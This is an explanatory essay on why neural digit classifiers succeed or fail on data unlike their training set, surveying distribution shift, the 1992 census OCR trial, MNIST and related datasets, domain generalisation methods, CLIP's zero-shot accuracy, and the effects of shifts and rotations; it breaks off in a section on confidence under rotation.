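# When Neural Classifiers Succeed or Fail on Inputs Unlike Their Training Data

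## What does it mean for a classifier to work on unfamiliar inputs?

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories using a rule it fits to labelled examples. In digit recognition, the input is a small image and the categories are the ten digits. Researchers have worked on this task since the late 1980s, partly because reading zip codes was commercially valuable and partly because the images are small and there are few categories.

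Digit classifiers behave inconsistently on images unlike their training data. A network trained on ordinary handwriting sometimes correctly labels stylised digits that resemble nothing it was trained on, but then fails on a seven because it has a short bar across the stem. Explaining both results requires understanding what training does and what a test score measures.

### From pixels to scores

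The network receives an image as a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. It multiplies these numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. It repeats these steps over several layers. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are no better than guesses. Training runs labelled examples through the network and measures how far its scores are from the desired ones. The back-propagation algorithm then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, and the program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Statisticians call this procedure empirical risk minimisation (ERM) because it minimises only the average error on the training examples.

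*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a small network with ten output units, one for each digit. For an image of a 3, the desired output was +1 on the unit for 3 and −1 on the other nine. After thirty passes through 9,840 training digits, the network misclassified 1.1% of them and 3.4% of the digits held back for testing.

The 1989 network was convolutional, the design used in most of the digit experiments since. A unit in the first layer connects only to a 5-by-5 patch of the image. Its 25 weights and one constant make it a detector for some local pattern, such as the end of a stroke. The network applies the same 26 numbers at every position. The resulting grid of responses, called a feature map, shows where in the image the pattern occurs. The first layer computed four such maps of 24 by 24 units. A second layer averaged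 each map over 2-by-2 blocks, which halves the resolution and makes the exact position of a stroke matter less. Another pair of layers repeated these two steps on the output of the first pair, combining simple patterns into larger ones on twelve maps. Each of the ten output units connected to every unit in the final set of maps. Because so many units share their weights, the network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 adjustable numbers.

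### What a held-out test measures

A program that merely stored its training examples would score perfectly on them. Researchers therefore set part of the labelled data aside before training and measure accuracy on this held-out test set. The method rests on an assumption about where the data come from. Picture a source that produces images x with labels y, some combinations often and others rarely. This is the training distribution, written p(x, y). If the training and test examples all come independently from p, then the share of test errors estimates the error rate of the classifier f on further examples from the same source:

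ε_p(f) = probability that f(x) ≠ y, when (x, y) comes from p

The estimate is good. With 10,000 test images and an error rate of 1%, its standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000), or about a tenth of a percentage point.

That precision applies only to p. If the images in use come from another distribution, q(x, y), the error rate ε_q(f) is a different quantity. No amount of test data from p can determine it, because two classifiers can agree on every image that p produces and disagree on all the rest.

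This happens in ordinary digit networks. In MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black in every image, and black is stored as zero. In a simple network where every first-layer unit connects to every pixel, a weight attached to a corner pixel always multiplies zero, so it never affects the error, and plain training leaves it at its random starting value. The test images have black corners too, so these weights don't affect the test results. If the same digits appear on a light background, the corner pixels are no longer zero, and each of these weights adds noise to its unit's sum.

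*Generalization in neural networks* (Rohlfs, 2022) separates generalisation across samples (new cases from the same population) from generalisation across distributions (cases from a new population). The usual test measures generalisation across samples. Practitioners learned the difference early. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) reported on a government trial of character readers and gave prospective buyers a single recommendation, to test any system thoroughly on data from their own application.

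A score can also fail to carry over when the task changes, even if the digits are of the same kind. Netzer, Wang and colleagues, in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011), point out that one wrong digit makes the whole house number wrong. Their best system read 90.6% of single digits correctly. If its errors were independent, it would read about 67% of four-digit numbers correctly. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) builds multi-digit test numbers from digits whose writers are known, and finds that classifiers that do well on isolated digits can do poorly on these numbers.

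### Three ways the data can change

Distribution shift is any difference between p(x, y) and q(x, y). *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) uses the terms "source distribution" and "target distribution". In experiments, the training examples come from the source dataset and the test examples come from a different dataset, the target. Examples from the training distribution are in-distribution, and examples from any other distribution are out-of-distribution.

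A joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y), and the usual names for shifts depend on which factor changes.

In *covariate shift*, the images change but the rule that links image to label, p(y | x), stays the same. Grother (1993), in *Cross Validation Comparison of NIST OCR Databases*, compared digits written by census field staff and high-school students, and noted that the European crossed seven was far more common among the students. A crossed seven is still a seven in both collections, and only its frequency differs.

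*Label shift* is a change in how often each class occurs, while the appearance of each class, p(x | y), stays the same. Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of every digit gives one sloppy shape a 55% probability of being a "4" and 45% of being a "9". We then use it on price tags, where nines are three times as common as fours. By Bayes' rule, we multiply each probability by q(y)/p(y), the class's new frequency divided by its old one, and rescale. This gives about 29% for "4" and 71% for "9", so the best answer changes even though people write the digits the same way. Label shift is the easiest shift to correct if we know the new frequencies.

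*Concept shift* means that the correct label for the same image changes. In Kannada, a script of southern India, the signs for 3 and 7 look much like the 2 of MNIST. In *Fonts-2-Handwriting* (2019), an MNIST-trained network labelled all the Kannada threes and 97.7% of the Kannada sevens as "2", which the paper calls *correct* misclassification. The network had recognised the shape, so better shape recognition would not help. The correct label depends on which script the writer was using, and the image of a single digit may not show that.

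Real changes usually combine these shifts. Going from envelopes to price labels, for example, replaces handwriting with print and also changes how often each digit appears. The line between covariate and concept shift is also less firm than the algebra suggests, because p(y | x) is undefined for images that p never produces. A set of handwritten digits doesn't determine how a neon 5 on a shop front should be labelled. People assume it is a 5, so in such cases the assumption that the labelling rule stays fixed comes from them rather than from the data.

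Most of the digit experiments involve one kind of covariate shift, a change in style. Style here means anything that can vary without changing the correct label, such as font, stroke width, colour or background.

### Different to whom?

Calling two images "superficially different" is a human judgement that does not correspond to how many pixels differ or how poorly a network will perform.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 255. Inverting black and white replaces each value v with 255 − v, which changes every pixel, but any reader still recognizes the digit at once. A bar across the stem of a seven changes perhaps fifteen or twenty pixels. Yet *Multi-Subspace Neural Network for Image Recognition* (2020) lists the mistakes of one network trained on MNIST, and all the sevens it misclassified as twos have such a bar. The paper suggests that the bar can pass for the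 foot of a 2. In the 1990s, Grother had offered another reason, that patterns rare in the training set, such as crossed sevens, have only a weak effect on a neural network's weights. The two explanations are compatible, because a bar low on the stem resembles part of a 2, and training on few crossed sevens does little to teach the network the difference. One network's errors are thin evidence of how often this happens, but they show that changing a few pixels can be enough to cause a misclassification.

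Success can be just as hard to predict by eye. Le Cun and colleagues printed a selection of digits that their network had classified correctly, and described them as quite unlike anything in the training set. Because the selection includes only successes, it doesn't show how often the network classified such digits correctly.

A shift that statistical tests can detect may not harm a classifier. *Failing Loudly* (2018) applied such tests to MNIST's own training and test images, which nearly everybody treats as two samples from one source. The tests found a difference: the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The probability of so large a discrepancy arising by chance was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, yet a separate check for harm found none. With enough data, tests can detect a difference between almost any two datasets.

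Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, argues that the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs is arbitrary, because distance in pixels often has little to do with how hard an image is to classify and everything outside the training set is in a sense out-of-distribution. This seems right for a single image, which could have come from many distributions. It is less convincing for whole datasets, because the way the images were gathered determines what a test score estimates, whatever the images look like.

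### Five sets of digits

Five collections recur in the experiments, usually with one as source and another as target.

| Dataset | Origin | Look | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPS | Handwritten zip codes on mail passing through Buffalo, New York | 16×16 pixels, grey | 7,291 training and 2,007 test digits |
| MNIST | Digits handwritten by US census staff and high-school students | 28×28, grey; light digit centred on black | 60,000 training and 10,000 test |
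| SVHN | House numbers cropped from Google Street View photographs | 32×32, colour; blur, shadows, parts of neighbouring digits | 73,257 training and 26,032 test, plus 531,131 easier extras |
| MNIST-M | MNIST digits blended into patches of colour photographs | 28×28 or 32×32, colour; textured background | About 68,000 |
| SYN | Digits rendered from Windows fonts | 32×32, colour; varied position, angle, colours and blur | About 500,000 |

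MNIST owes its mixed authorship to a 1992 census trial, in which systems trained on the census staff's digits did badly on the students'.

Ganin and Lempitsky made both MNIST-M and SYN to study shift. For MNIST-M, they took the absolute difference between a digit image and a random photo patch in each colour channel of each pixel, so the digit appears as a region where the photo's colours are inverted. The stroke shapes are exactly MNIST's, so comparing the two datasets tests only the effect of background. They judged the result only slightly harder for a person, but "quite distinct" for a network trained on MNIST, because the background and strokes no longer have constant brightness. For SYN, they tuned the amount of variation by hand to imitate SVHN, and named the clutter in real street scenes as the biggest remaining difference.

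*Domain Separation Networks* (2016) lists scale, clutter, blur, embossing, slant, contrast and rotation among the variations in SVHN images, but notes that the digit shapes vary little, as one would expect of signs made to be read from the street. Netzer and colleagues reported human accuracy of 98.0% on SVHN, and two people who read the USPS test digits got about 97.5% right. These are rough figures from a few readers under different conditions, but they provide no evidence that people find street photographs harder to read than tidy scans of handwriting.

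Image counts differ a little between papers. *Multiple Source Domain Adaptation with Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2017) uses 68,002 MNIST-M images, while *Incremental Unsupervised Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2020) uses 65,000, along with 488,953 SYN images. These differences matter much less than how the experimenters trained their networks.

### Right, unsure or confidently wrong

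Accuracy treats all wrong answers alike. On unfamiliar inputs it is worth splitting them by how confident the classifier was. Most current networks turn their scores z into confidences that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

confidence in class k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A classifier's answer on an unfamiliar input can be correct, wrong with low confidence, or wrong with high confidence. The two kinds of error have very different consequences. A mail-sorting machine can pass an envelope to a clerk when its confidence is low, but it sends a confidently misread one to the wrong town.

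Passing a case on in this way is called abstention, or rejection in the older literature. Wilkinson and colleagues define the error rate as the share of *accepted* characters that the system gets wrong, so it depends on how many characters the system rejects. The 1989 network accepted a digit only if its highest output exceeded one threshold, its second-highest stayed below another, and the gap between them exceeded a third threshold. Rejecting 5.7% of the test digits reduced the error rate from 3.4% to 1%. The network misread about 92 of the 2,707 test digits, and the roughly 154 it rejected included about 66 of those errors and 88 digits it had read correctly. Its developers acknowledged that they chose the thresholds on the test set itself, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should.

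So most of the errors on digits from the training distribution did have low confidence, but this may not be true of other inputs. A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given at 90% confidence are correct nine times in ten. Like accuracy, calibration measured on p is not guaranteed to hold on q. Spratling notes that current networks are prone to high-confidence errors on samples far from the training data.

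This can happen because the softmax formula computes confidence only from the gaps between scores. If two classes are in contention and their scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring class gets 88% confidence. If they differ by 4, it gets 98%. An unfamiliar image that produces larger responses throughout the network, perhaps only because its contrast is higher, can widen the gap without containing better evidence for the answer. The ten confidences must also add up to 1 whatever the image shows, so a digit network given a capital B still has to divide its confidence among the ten digits. If most of it goes to "8", the answer will pass a confidence threshold.

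## How well do digit recognisers read other handwriting, printed fonts and street signs?

Le Cun and colleagues tested their 1989 network on handwriting from unfamiliar writers and on printed digits in fonts that the training set lacked. Their data combined 9,298 handwritten digits from the mail with 3,349 printed digits in 35 fonts. They trained the network on 7,291 handwritten and 2,549 printed digits and tested it on another 2,007 handwritten and 700 printed ones.

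The network misread about 92 digits, an overall error rate of 3.4%. All of these errors were on handwriting, where they amount to 4.6% of the 2,007 digits. The network made no errors on the new fonts, so what it learned from some fonts carried over to others. The result doesn't show that a network trained only on handwriting can read print, because this one had also trained on thousands of printed digits.

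If the 700 printed digits were independent, a perfect score would put the true error rate below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But digits in one font share a design, so the number of fonts matters more than the number of digits. The collection averaged 96 digits per font, which means the test covered only about seven fonts. The result is encouraging for ordinary typefaces but provides little evidence about ornamental ones.

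The 4.6% error rate on handwriting overstates how often the network itself was at fault. Le Cun and colleagues traced about half of the errors to faulty segmentation, the step that cuts a zip code into single digits, and another quarter to wrong labels in the data. That leaves about two dozen errors, a little over 1% of the handwritten digits, and some of those images were ambiguous even to people. The printed digits came from a ready-made font database, so they probably had fewer segmentation and labelling faults.

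LeCun's *LeNet-5*, a set of web demonstrations of a larger network from the 1990s, shows digits in unusual styles, much like the "atypical" digits in the 1989 paper. According to the caption, the network recognised all of them, "even though they bear little similarity with the training examples". Both selections contain only successes. Estimating a success rate requires collecting unfamiliar digits without knowing how the network will do on them.

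### The census trial of 1992

The US Census Bureau tested this on a large scale, partly by accident. Its staff had heard for almost three decades that machines would soon read handwriting, and after the 1990 census they wanted to find out whether machines could do it yet. Together with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the bureau invited developers to a common test, which Wilkinson and colleagues describe.

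Twenty-nine groups signed up and 26 returned results. Each group received a disc, SD3, of more than 300,000 labelled characters that it could use for training. A second disc, TD1, held unlabelled characters for the test. Permanent field workers of the Census Bureau wrote the SD3 characters. The bureau sent forms to 3,400 of them, and 2,100 returned completed forms. The TD1 characters came from 500 high-school students, who filled in similar forms as a short exercise in their mathematics and science classes.

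About half of the systems read more than 95% of the test digits correctly. The best one, from the company OCR Systems, misread 1.56%. A person who labelled the first 10,000 digits at about two per second did about as well, getting 1.57% wrong. AT&T Bell Laboratories, where the 1989 network was developed, entered four systems with error rates between 3.2% and 4.8%. The weakest entry misread about a fifth of the digits.

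Most participants said the students' characters looked different from the training characters and were harder to read. Patrick Grother of NIST ran a check that one of them had suggested. He wanted to compare the two collections rather than the competing systems, so he used one simple classifier throughout.

Grother's classifier was a nearest-neighbour method, so it stored the training examples and had no weights to train. It compressed each 1,024-pixel image into 48 numbers that capture the main ways digit images vary. To label a new digit, it measured the distance from that digit's 48 numbers to those of every stored digit. Each stored digit added to the score for its own class, by an amount that fell steeply with distance, and the classifier chose the class with the highest score.

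Grother took 500 writers from each collection and divided them into ten blocks of 50. To test a collection on itself, he stored the digits of 450 writers and classified those of the other 50, repeating this for every block. To test across collections, he stored the digits of 450 writers from one collection and classified the digits of all 500 writers from the other. He did the same with capital and small letters, for which SD3 supplied slightly fewer writers. The table gives the mean error rates. (The conference report heads these columns "Correct %", but its captions and discussion make clear that they are errors.)

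| Characters | Trained on | Error on census workers (SD3) | Error on students (TD1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Census workers | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Digits | Students | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| Capital letters | Census workers | 14.2% | 19.4% |
| Capital letters | Students | 19.3% | 16.5% |
| Small letters | Census workers | 19.6% | 23.5% |
| Small letters | Students | 25.9% | 19.2% |

When the classifier was trained on the census workers' digits, it made four times as many errors on the students' digits as on other workers' digits, but when it was trained on the students' digits, it did about equally well on both groups. Grother concluded that the students' digits were varied enough to cover the workers' digits as well.

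Training on the other group's digits roughly doubled the error rate in both directions. Within each column of the table, only the training digits change, and the switch raised the error rate from 3.8% to 6.8% on the students' digits and from 1.7% to 3.5% on the workers'. The student-trained classifier did "equally well" on both groups only because the workers' digits were easier, so I would not take that phrase to mean it transferred without loss.

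The results for letters were different. For both capitals and small letters, recognisers trained on each collection did best on that collection's own writers and clearly worse on the other group, so neither collection produced a more general recogniser.

The students' digits may have been harder for a classifier trained on the workers' digits partly because the workers who returned their forms were presumably more motivated than the students, who had to fill theirs in during class. The students also wrote many more crossed sevens, and there is direct evidence that these contributed. Kodak entered two systems that differed only in their training data, and adding crossed sevens to SD3 cut the error rate on the students' digits from 4.7% to 4.1%. AEG, a German company, retrained its system on in-house digits after the conference, and its error rate fell from 3.4% to 2.9%.

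Grother pointed out that rare shapes have little effect on a neural network's weights, but this can't be the whole explanation. His own classifier's error rate quadrupled even though it had no such weights, and a few stored crossed sevens can outweigh all the other stored examples when a new crossed seven lies close to them.

Another possible cause is the software that cut the forms into characters. NIST had used an older program on the workers' forms, and it often failed when digits touched or overlapped. From the roughly 65,000 digits in each set of 500 forms, the older program extracted 53,449 usable ones, and the newer program, which NIST ran on the students' forms, extracted 58,646. If digits that touch their neighbours also tend to be badly formed, the older program had filtered difficult digits out of SD3, and the workers' handwriting was less tidy than the digits in that collection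 suggest. Grother wrote that the role of the different writers "has not been proven", and he thought the results for letters weakened the case for it.

### How MNIST hid the problem

LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, responded by mixing the two collections. They took half the digits in each of MNIST's training and test sets from the census workers and half from the students, and no writer appeared in both sets. According to Mehlig (2019), in *Artificial Neural Networks*, they scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, keeping its proportions, and placed it in a frame of 28 by 28 pixels with its centre of mass in the middle.

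Mixing the two groups of writers made MNIST a fairer test of learning methods, since the result no longer depended on which group a researcher trained on. It also removed the shift that the census trial had exposed, because both groups now appear in the training and test sets in the same proportions and with the same framing. Mehlig gives 99.77% as the best accuracy on the MNIST test set, achieved by several convolutional networks working together on digits from new writers in the same two populations they were trained on.

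In an exercise from Mehlig's lecture notes, students draw their own digits on an iPad and give them to a convolutional network trained on MNIST. One such network read 98.99% of MNIST's digits correctly, but these networks had great difficulty with the raw drawings. Accuracy reached about 90% after Mehlig's collaborators scaled and centred the drawings like MNIST's digits.

The drawings still had noticeably different strokes, which were much thinner than MNIST's. A published method for normalising handwriting can set stroke thickness, and MNIST's strokes measure about 9.7 on its scale. With the drawings' strokes set to 10, the network read 58 of 60 correctly, or about 97%.

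Sixty digits are too few for a precise estimate, as Mehlig notes. The 95% confidence interval for 58 out of 60 runs from about 89% to 99%, and if the earlier 90% came from the same 60 digits, the improvement is four digits. The evidence for scaling and centring is stronger, because the network clearly failed before that correction. Both steps changed only the images, so the network had already learned shapes that it could apply to new handwriting, provided the digits matched its training data in size, position and line width.

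In the 2019 notes, Mehlig also asks how MNIST-trained networks would do on digits drawn in a program such as Paint, but leaves that question to the reader.

### From MNIST to four other collections

Researchers have used a larger and more regular test since 2018. In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) trained a small convolutional network on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested it on USPS, MNIST-M, SYN and SVHN. They resized all images to 32 by 32 pixels and gave the grey ones three identical colour channels so the network could accept them. The network was not trained on any images from the four target datasets, so the results are source-only accuracies.

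Researchers still use this test. *Dealing with the Evil Twins* (2025) trains on the first 10,000 MNIST digits and reports the average over the same four targets. It uses a different type of network, so its scores are not strictly comparable. *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (Heidari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives results for 13 training methods. The table shows the accuracy of six of them, in per cent.

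| Training method | USPS | MNIST-M | SYN | SVHN | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training (ERM) | 76.9 | 52.7 | 39.7 | 27.8 | 49.3 |
| Adversarial images, Volpi and colleagues | 77.3 | 60.4 | 45.3 | 35.5 | 54.6 |
| Random distortions (RandAugment) | 77.3 | 74.0 | 59.6 | 54.8 | 66.4 |
| Progressively expanded styles (PDEN) | 85.3 | 82.2 | 69.4 | 62.2 | 74.8 |
| Learned distortions (AdvST) | 94.8 | 79.8 | 78.1 | 67.5 | 80.1 |
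| Bi-level training, Heidari and colleagues | 96.0 | 85.2 | 79.8 | 70.1 | 82.7 |

Digit recognisers with plain training do badly on these unfamiliar digits, and worst on street numbers. The most common digit in SVHN, a dataset of street numbers, is 1, which makes up just under 20% of the test images. A program that always answered "1" would therefore score only eight percentage points below the MNIST-trained network.

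The result on MNIST-M is easier to interpret because only the background differs from MNIST. A network that reads nearly all of MNIST reads 53% of MNIST-M. SYN varies colour, position, angle and blur as well as font, so the score of 39.7% doesn't show how much the fonts alone matter. None of the four targets is plain black type on white paper, which would directly test whether a network trained on handwriting can read print.

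A network trained on MNIST reads 77% of the USPS test digits, although they too are handwritten on a plain background. These are the 2,007 handwritten digits from the 1989 experiment, in which a network trained on other digits from the same post office read about 95% of them.

*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) attributes the difficulty of USPS to its low resolution and to differences in slant, thickness and shape. The size of the digits within their images probably contributes too. Le Cun and colleagues scaled the USPS digits to fill their 16-by-16 images, whereas an MNIST digit spans at most 20 of 28 pixels, leaving an empty border. When both are resized to 32 by 32, a USPS digit can be 32 pixels tall and an MNIST digit only about 23. The network is therefore tested on digits up to 40% larger than any it trained on, and Mehlig's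 exercise suggests how much this size difference can matter.

### What the better methods add

The better methods in the table all train the network on a wider range of images, which they make from the same MNIST digits.

Volpi and colleagues let the network's own weaknesses decide what to add. They start from a training image x₀ with label y and change its pixels step by step to increase

ℓ(x, y) − (γ/2) ‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖²

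Here ℓ is the network's error on the altered image x, and g is the list of values in its last hidden layer. The first term makes the image harder to classify. The second penalises changes to g, the network's internal description of the digit, and the constant γ sets the strength of this penalty. The method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label, continues training, and repeats the cycle.

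In their own experiments, this raised accuracy on SVHN, MNIST-M and SYN but lowered it on USPS. They suggest that USPS is so similar to MNIST that preparing for very different styles reduced accuracy on it. Heidari and colleagues instead report a tiny gain on USPS for the same method. Whether the method helps or hurts there probably depends on the settings, but neither result shows much benefit on the target most like the source.

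RandAugment is a simpler method that picks distortions at random from a fixed list, without searching for the network's weak points. It raises the mean from 49.3% to 66.4%, about half of the total improvement in the table.

Heidari and colleagues build on the same idea. They apply five groups of transformations to the MNIST digits. One group shifts colours and contrast, one rotates and shears, one inverts the image, one alters fine texture, and one rescales the digit and covers part of it. A second, smaller network summarises the style of a batch of images and uses the summary to rescale the main network's features. Training alternates between teaching the main network to classify the original digits and teaching the smaller one to make that classification work on the transformed digits as well. A further term in the training objective keeps the answers stable under small worst-case changes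 to the image. Without that term, the mean falls from 82.7% to 79.2%, slightly below the AdvST result.

These gains are large, but although no target image enters training, the researchers know what the targets look like when they choose the transformations. Their list includes inversion and colour shifts, which prepare a model well for MNIST-M and SVHN. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind tend to do well on targets that resemble the altered training images and poorly on others, which they call a lottery. They also varied each setting in turn and used the values that scored best on SYN, one of the four targets. This gives the method a slight advantage that it would not have on an unknown target, but it doesn't explain the gains, because the differences between neighbouring settings were mostly small.

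Training on altered MNIST digits can close the gap on USPS but has not closed it on SVHN. On USPS, the best method reaches 96.0%, about the same as the 1989 network that trained on the mail digits themselves. On SVHN it still misreads three digits in ten, while Netzer and colleagues' 2011 system, which trained on house numbers, misread about one in ten.

### More varied training digits

Altering one collection is a substitute for having several. Föll, Dubatovka and colleagues (2022), in *Gated Domain Units for Multi-source Domain Generalization*, trained networks on four of the five digit collections and tested them on the fifth. They used 25,000 training images from each collection except USPS, which has only 9,298 images in all. Plain training gave these accuracies:

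| Target left out of training | Accuracy after training on the other four | Accuracy after training on MNIST only |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.0% | (source) |
| USPS | 93.7% | 76.9% |
| SYN | 83.6% | 39.7% |
| SVHN | 70.2% | 27.8% |
| MNIST-M | 63.0% | 52.7% |

The last column repeats the plain-training results from Heidari and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the networks trained on four collections also had about eight times as many images. Still, plain training on varied digits gave the same accuracy on SVHN as the most elaborate method did with MNIST alone, so real variety in the training data seems to help about as much as a sophisticated method.

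MNIST-M is the exception. The networks misread more than a third of its images, even though the training data included the same kind of strokes on black in MNIST and digits on coloured backgrounds in SVHN and SYN. Apparently, learning strokes from one collection and backgrounds from another doesn't guarantee that a network can handle the two together. However, MNIST-M's inverted colours are unusual, and neither SVHN nor SYN has quite that effect. Föll and colleagues' own method, which combines several specialised classifiers according to how closely an image matches each one's speciality, raised the score on MNIST-M to 69.4% and reached 79.7% on SVHN.

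### From computer fonts to house numbers

In the best-known success at reading street numbers without labelled street numbers for training, Ganin and Lempitsky trained a network on SYN, a set of artificial digits made from fonts, and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. It read about 87% correctly. The same network trained on SVHN read about 92% correctly, so training on artificial digits lowered accuracy by only about five points.

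They then added unlabelled SVHN images to the training data. The network had to classify the SYN digits while learning features that a second classifier could not use to tell SYN images from SVHN images. This raised accuracy to about 91%, closing most of the remaining gap. Only the earlier 87% is a source-only result, because the network that reached 91% had trained on target images.

House numbers are mostly printed or moulded shapes, so fonts resemble them more than handwriting does. The network also benefited because Ganin and Lempitsky tuned SYN by hand to resemble SVHN. The number of training images may have helped too. Föll and colleagues' networks trained on only 25,000 SYN images and their accuracy on SVHN was 17 points lower, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to say how much of that gap is due to the number of images. These results therefore don't establish that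 print transfers to street signs and handwriting doesn't.

Training on difficult images is not enough by itself either. Ganin and Lempitsky also trained a network on SVHN's cluttered photographs and tested it on MNIST's clean scans. Without adaptation, it read fewer than 60% of the digits correctly. In the census trial, by contrast, training on the more varied collection had prepared a classifier quite well for the tidier one. Street numbers vary a great deal in lighting and background but little in shape, which is where handwritten digits vary.

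### A model trained on captions

If varied training data helps, a model trained on a large part of the web should read digits of every kind. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* with CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, trained to give similar outputs for an image and its own caption. To classify a digit, CLIP compares the image with ten short descriptions, one for each digit, and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled digits.

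CLIP, which had never trained on the task, classified 88% of MNIST digits correctly. MNIST is so easy that much simpler programs do better after training on it. Mehlig's simplest network, which has no hidden layers and just adds up weighted pixels, reaches about 90%.

CLIP was much better with computer-rendered text. Radford and colleagues turned sentences from film reviews into images and used a simple classifier on CLIP's image features to label each review as positive or negative. It was correct about 80% of the time, roughly as often as a basic method that received the words as text. But CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on complete house numbers from SVHN was 51%.

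Radford and colleagues looked for the reason in CLIP's training data. Rendered text is common in images on the web, but they found almost no images similar to MNIST digits. They concluded that CLIP had done little to solve the underlying problem of brittle generalisation. It avoids the problem by training on so much data that most inputs are familiar, but this failed for MNIST.

The explanation fits the other digit results, where accuracy depended on how closely the training images covered the target. The search showed that similar images were missing, but it didn't test whether adding them would have fixed the score. MNIST's images are also tiny, and enlarging them to CLIP's input size makes them blurry. Radford and colleagues suspected that this kind of blur hurt CLIP's performance on SVHN.

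CLIP's score is five years old and doesn't show what current vision-language models can read. A high MNIST score from a current model would also be hard to interpret, because copies of MNIST have been on the web for more than 25 years. A model trained on recent web data has probably trained on some of these digits, so testing it on them would not measure transfer to unfamiliar ones.

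## What happens when digits are rotated, inverted or distorted?

Most of the other collections differ from MNIST in several ways at once, so researchers also alter MNIST's own test digits in one way at a time. The effect on accuracy depends heavily on the alteration, partly because of the network's design, regardless of how it was trained.

### Why small shifts do little harm

A convolutional layer computes each feature map F from the image x with a single set of weights w and one constant b:

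F(i, j) = σ( b + Σ w(u, v) · x(i + u, j + v) )

Here i is the row, j is the column, the sum runs over the positions (u, v) in a small patch, and σ is the nonlinear function. If the digit moves d pixels to the right, the new image is x′(i, j) = x(i, j − d). Putting x′ into the formula gives F′(i, j) = F(i, j − d), which is the old map moved d pixels to the right. This holds for any weights, trained or random, as long as the digit stays clear of the border. Mathematicians call this property equivariance, meaning that the output changes in step with the input, as distinct from invariance, where the output stays the same.

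The averaging layers turn some of this equivariance into invariance. Suppose a detector's responses along one row of the map are 0 0 8 0 0 0. Averaging them in pairs gives 0 4 0. If the digit moves one pixel to the right, the responses become 0 0 0 8 0 0, but the averages don't change. If it moves another pixel, the averages become 0 0 4. A two-pixel shift in the image therefore moves the averaged response by one cell, and after a second averaging layer it takes a four-pixel shift to do the same. The invariance is uneven, because a response already on the right side of its pair crosses into the next pair when the digit moves just one pixel to the right.

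In the paper that introduced MNIST, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) explained the reason for discarding the exact positions of features. If an image has the end of a horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a vertical stroke lower down, it is a 7. The exact positions don't help identify the digit, and they can cause errors because they vary from one writer to the next.

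None of this protects against large shifts. In LeNet-5, the network of that paper, the last maps before the final layers are 5 by 5 cells, and the next layer has a separate weight for every cell. Training fits those weights to centred digits, so a large shift moves the responses to cells whose weights were fitted to different responses.

In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) tested a plain convolutional network that correctly classified 99.2% of the ordinary test digits but only 56.3% after they shifted the digits within the frame. So a network built from shift-equivariant layers can still be bad at classifying shifted digits.

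### Turning and resizing

Rotation lacks even the partial guarantee. Take a detector for upright edges that covers 3 by 3 pixels and has the weights −1, 0, 1 in each of its three rows. With 0 for black and 1 for white, its responses to the left edge of a light stroke are:

| Edge | Pixels in the patch, row by row | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | 0 1 1 / 0 1 1 / 0 1 1 | 3 |
| Upright, elsewhere in the image | the same, at the new position | 3 |
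| Turned by 45° | 0 0 1 / 0 1 1 / 1 1 1 | 2 |
| Turned by 90° | 0 0 0 / 1 1 1 / 1 1 1 | 0 |

A second detector with its weights turned by 90° would respond to the last edge with 3. The network may well have learned one, since digits contain horizontal strokes too. But that detector's responses go to a different feature map, and the design doesn't make the later layers treat the two maps as interchangeable. Turning the digit also moves its parts, so the corner of the 7 is no longer at the upper right.

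Changing a digit's size causes a similar problem, because the patches stay the same size. A detector for thin upright lines might have the weights −1, 2, −1 in each row. It outputs 6 for a line one pixel wide and 0 for the middle of a line three pixels wide.

In practice, networks tolerate moderate changes of both kinds. LeCun and colleagues estimated that LeNet-5 reads characters accurately when their size varies by up to about a factor of two, when they turn by up to 30° either way, and when they move up or down by up to half their height. They gave no figure for stroke width and didn't say what error rate they counted as accurate, and their pictures show only characters that the network got right. Mu and Gilmer's network correctly read 93.7% of moderately rotated digits and 96.0% of moderately scaled ones, which supports the estimate for those changes. Their result for shifted digits suggests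 that the estimate for movement doesn't hold for every network of this type.

### Confidence on turned digits

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained small convolutional networks on upright MNIST digits and tested them on digits rotated in steps of 15°, up to 180°. They compared seven methods of producing confidences. Accuracy fell as the angle grew, by about the same amount for every method, but the methods differed in how well their confidences reflected the fall.

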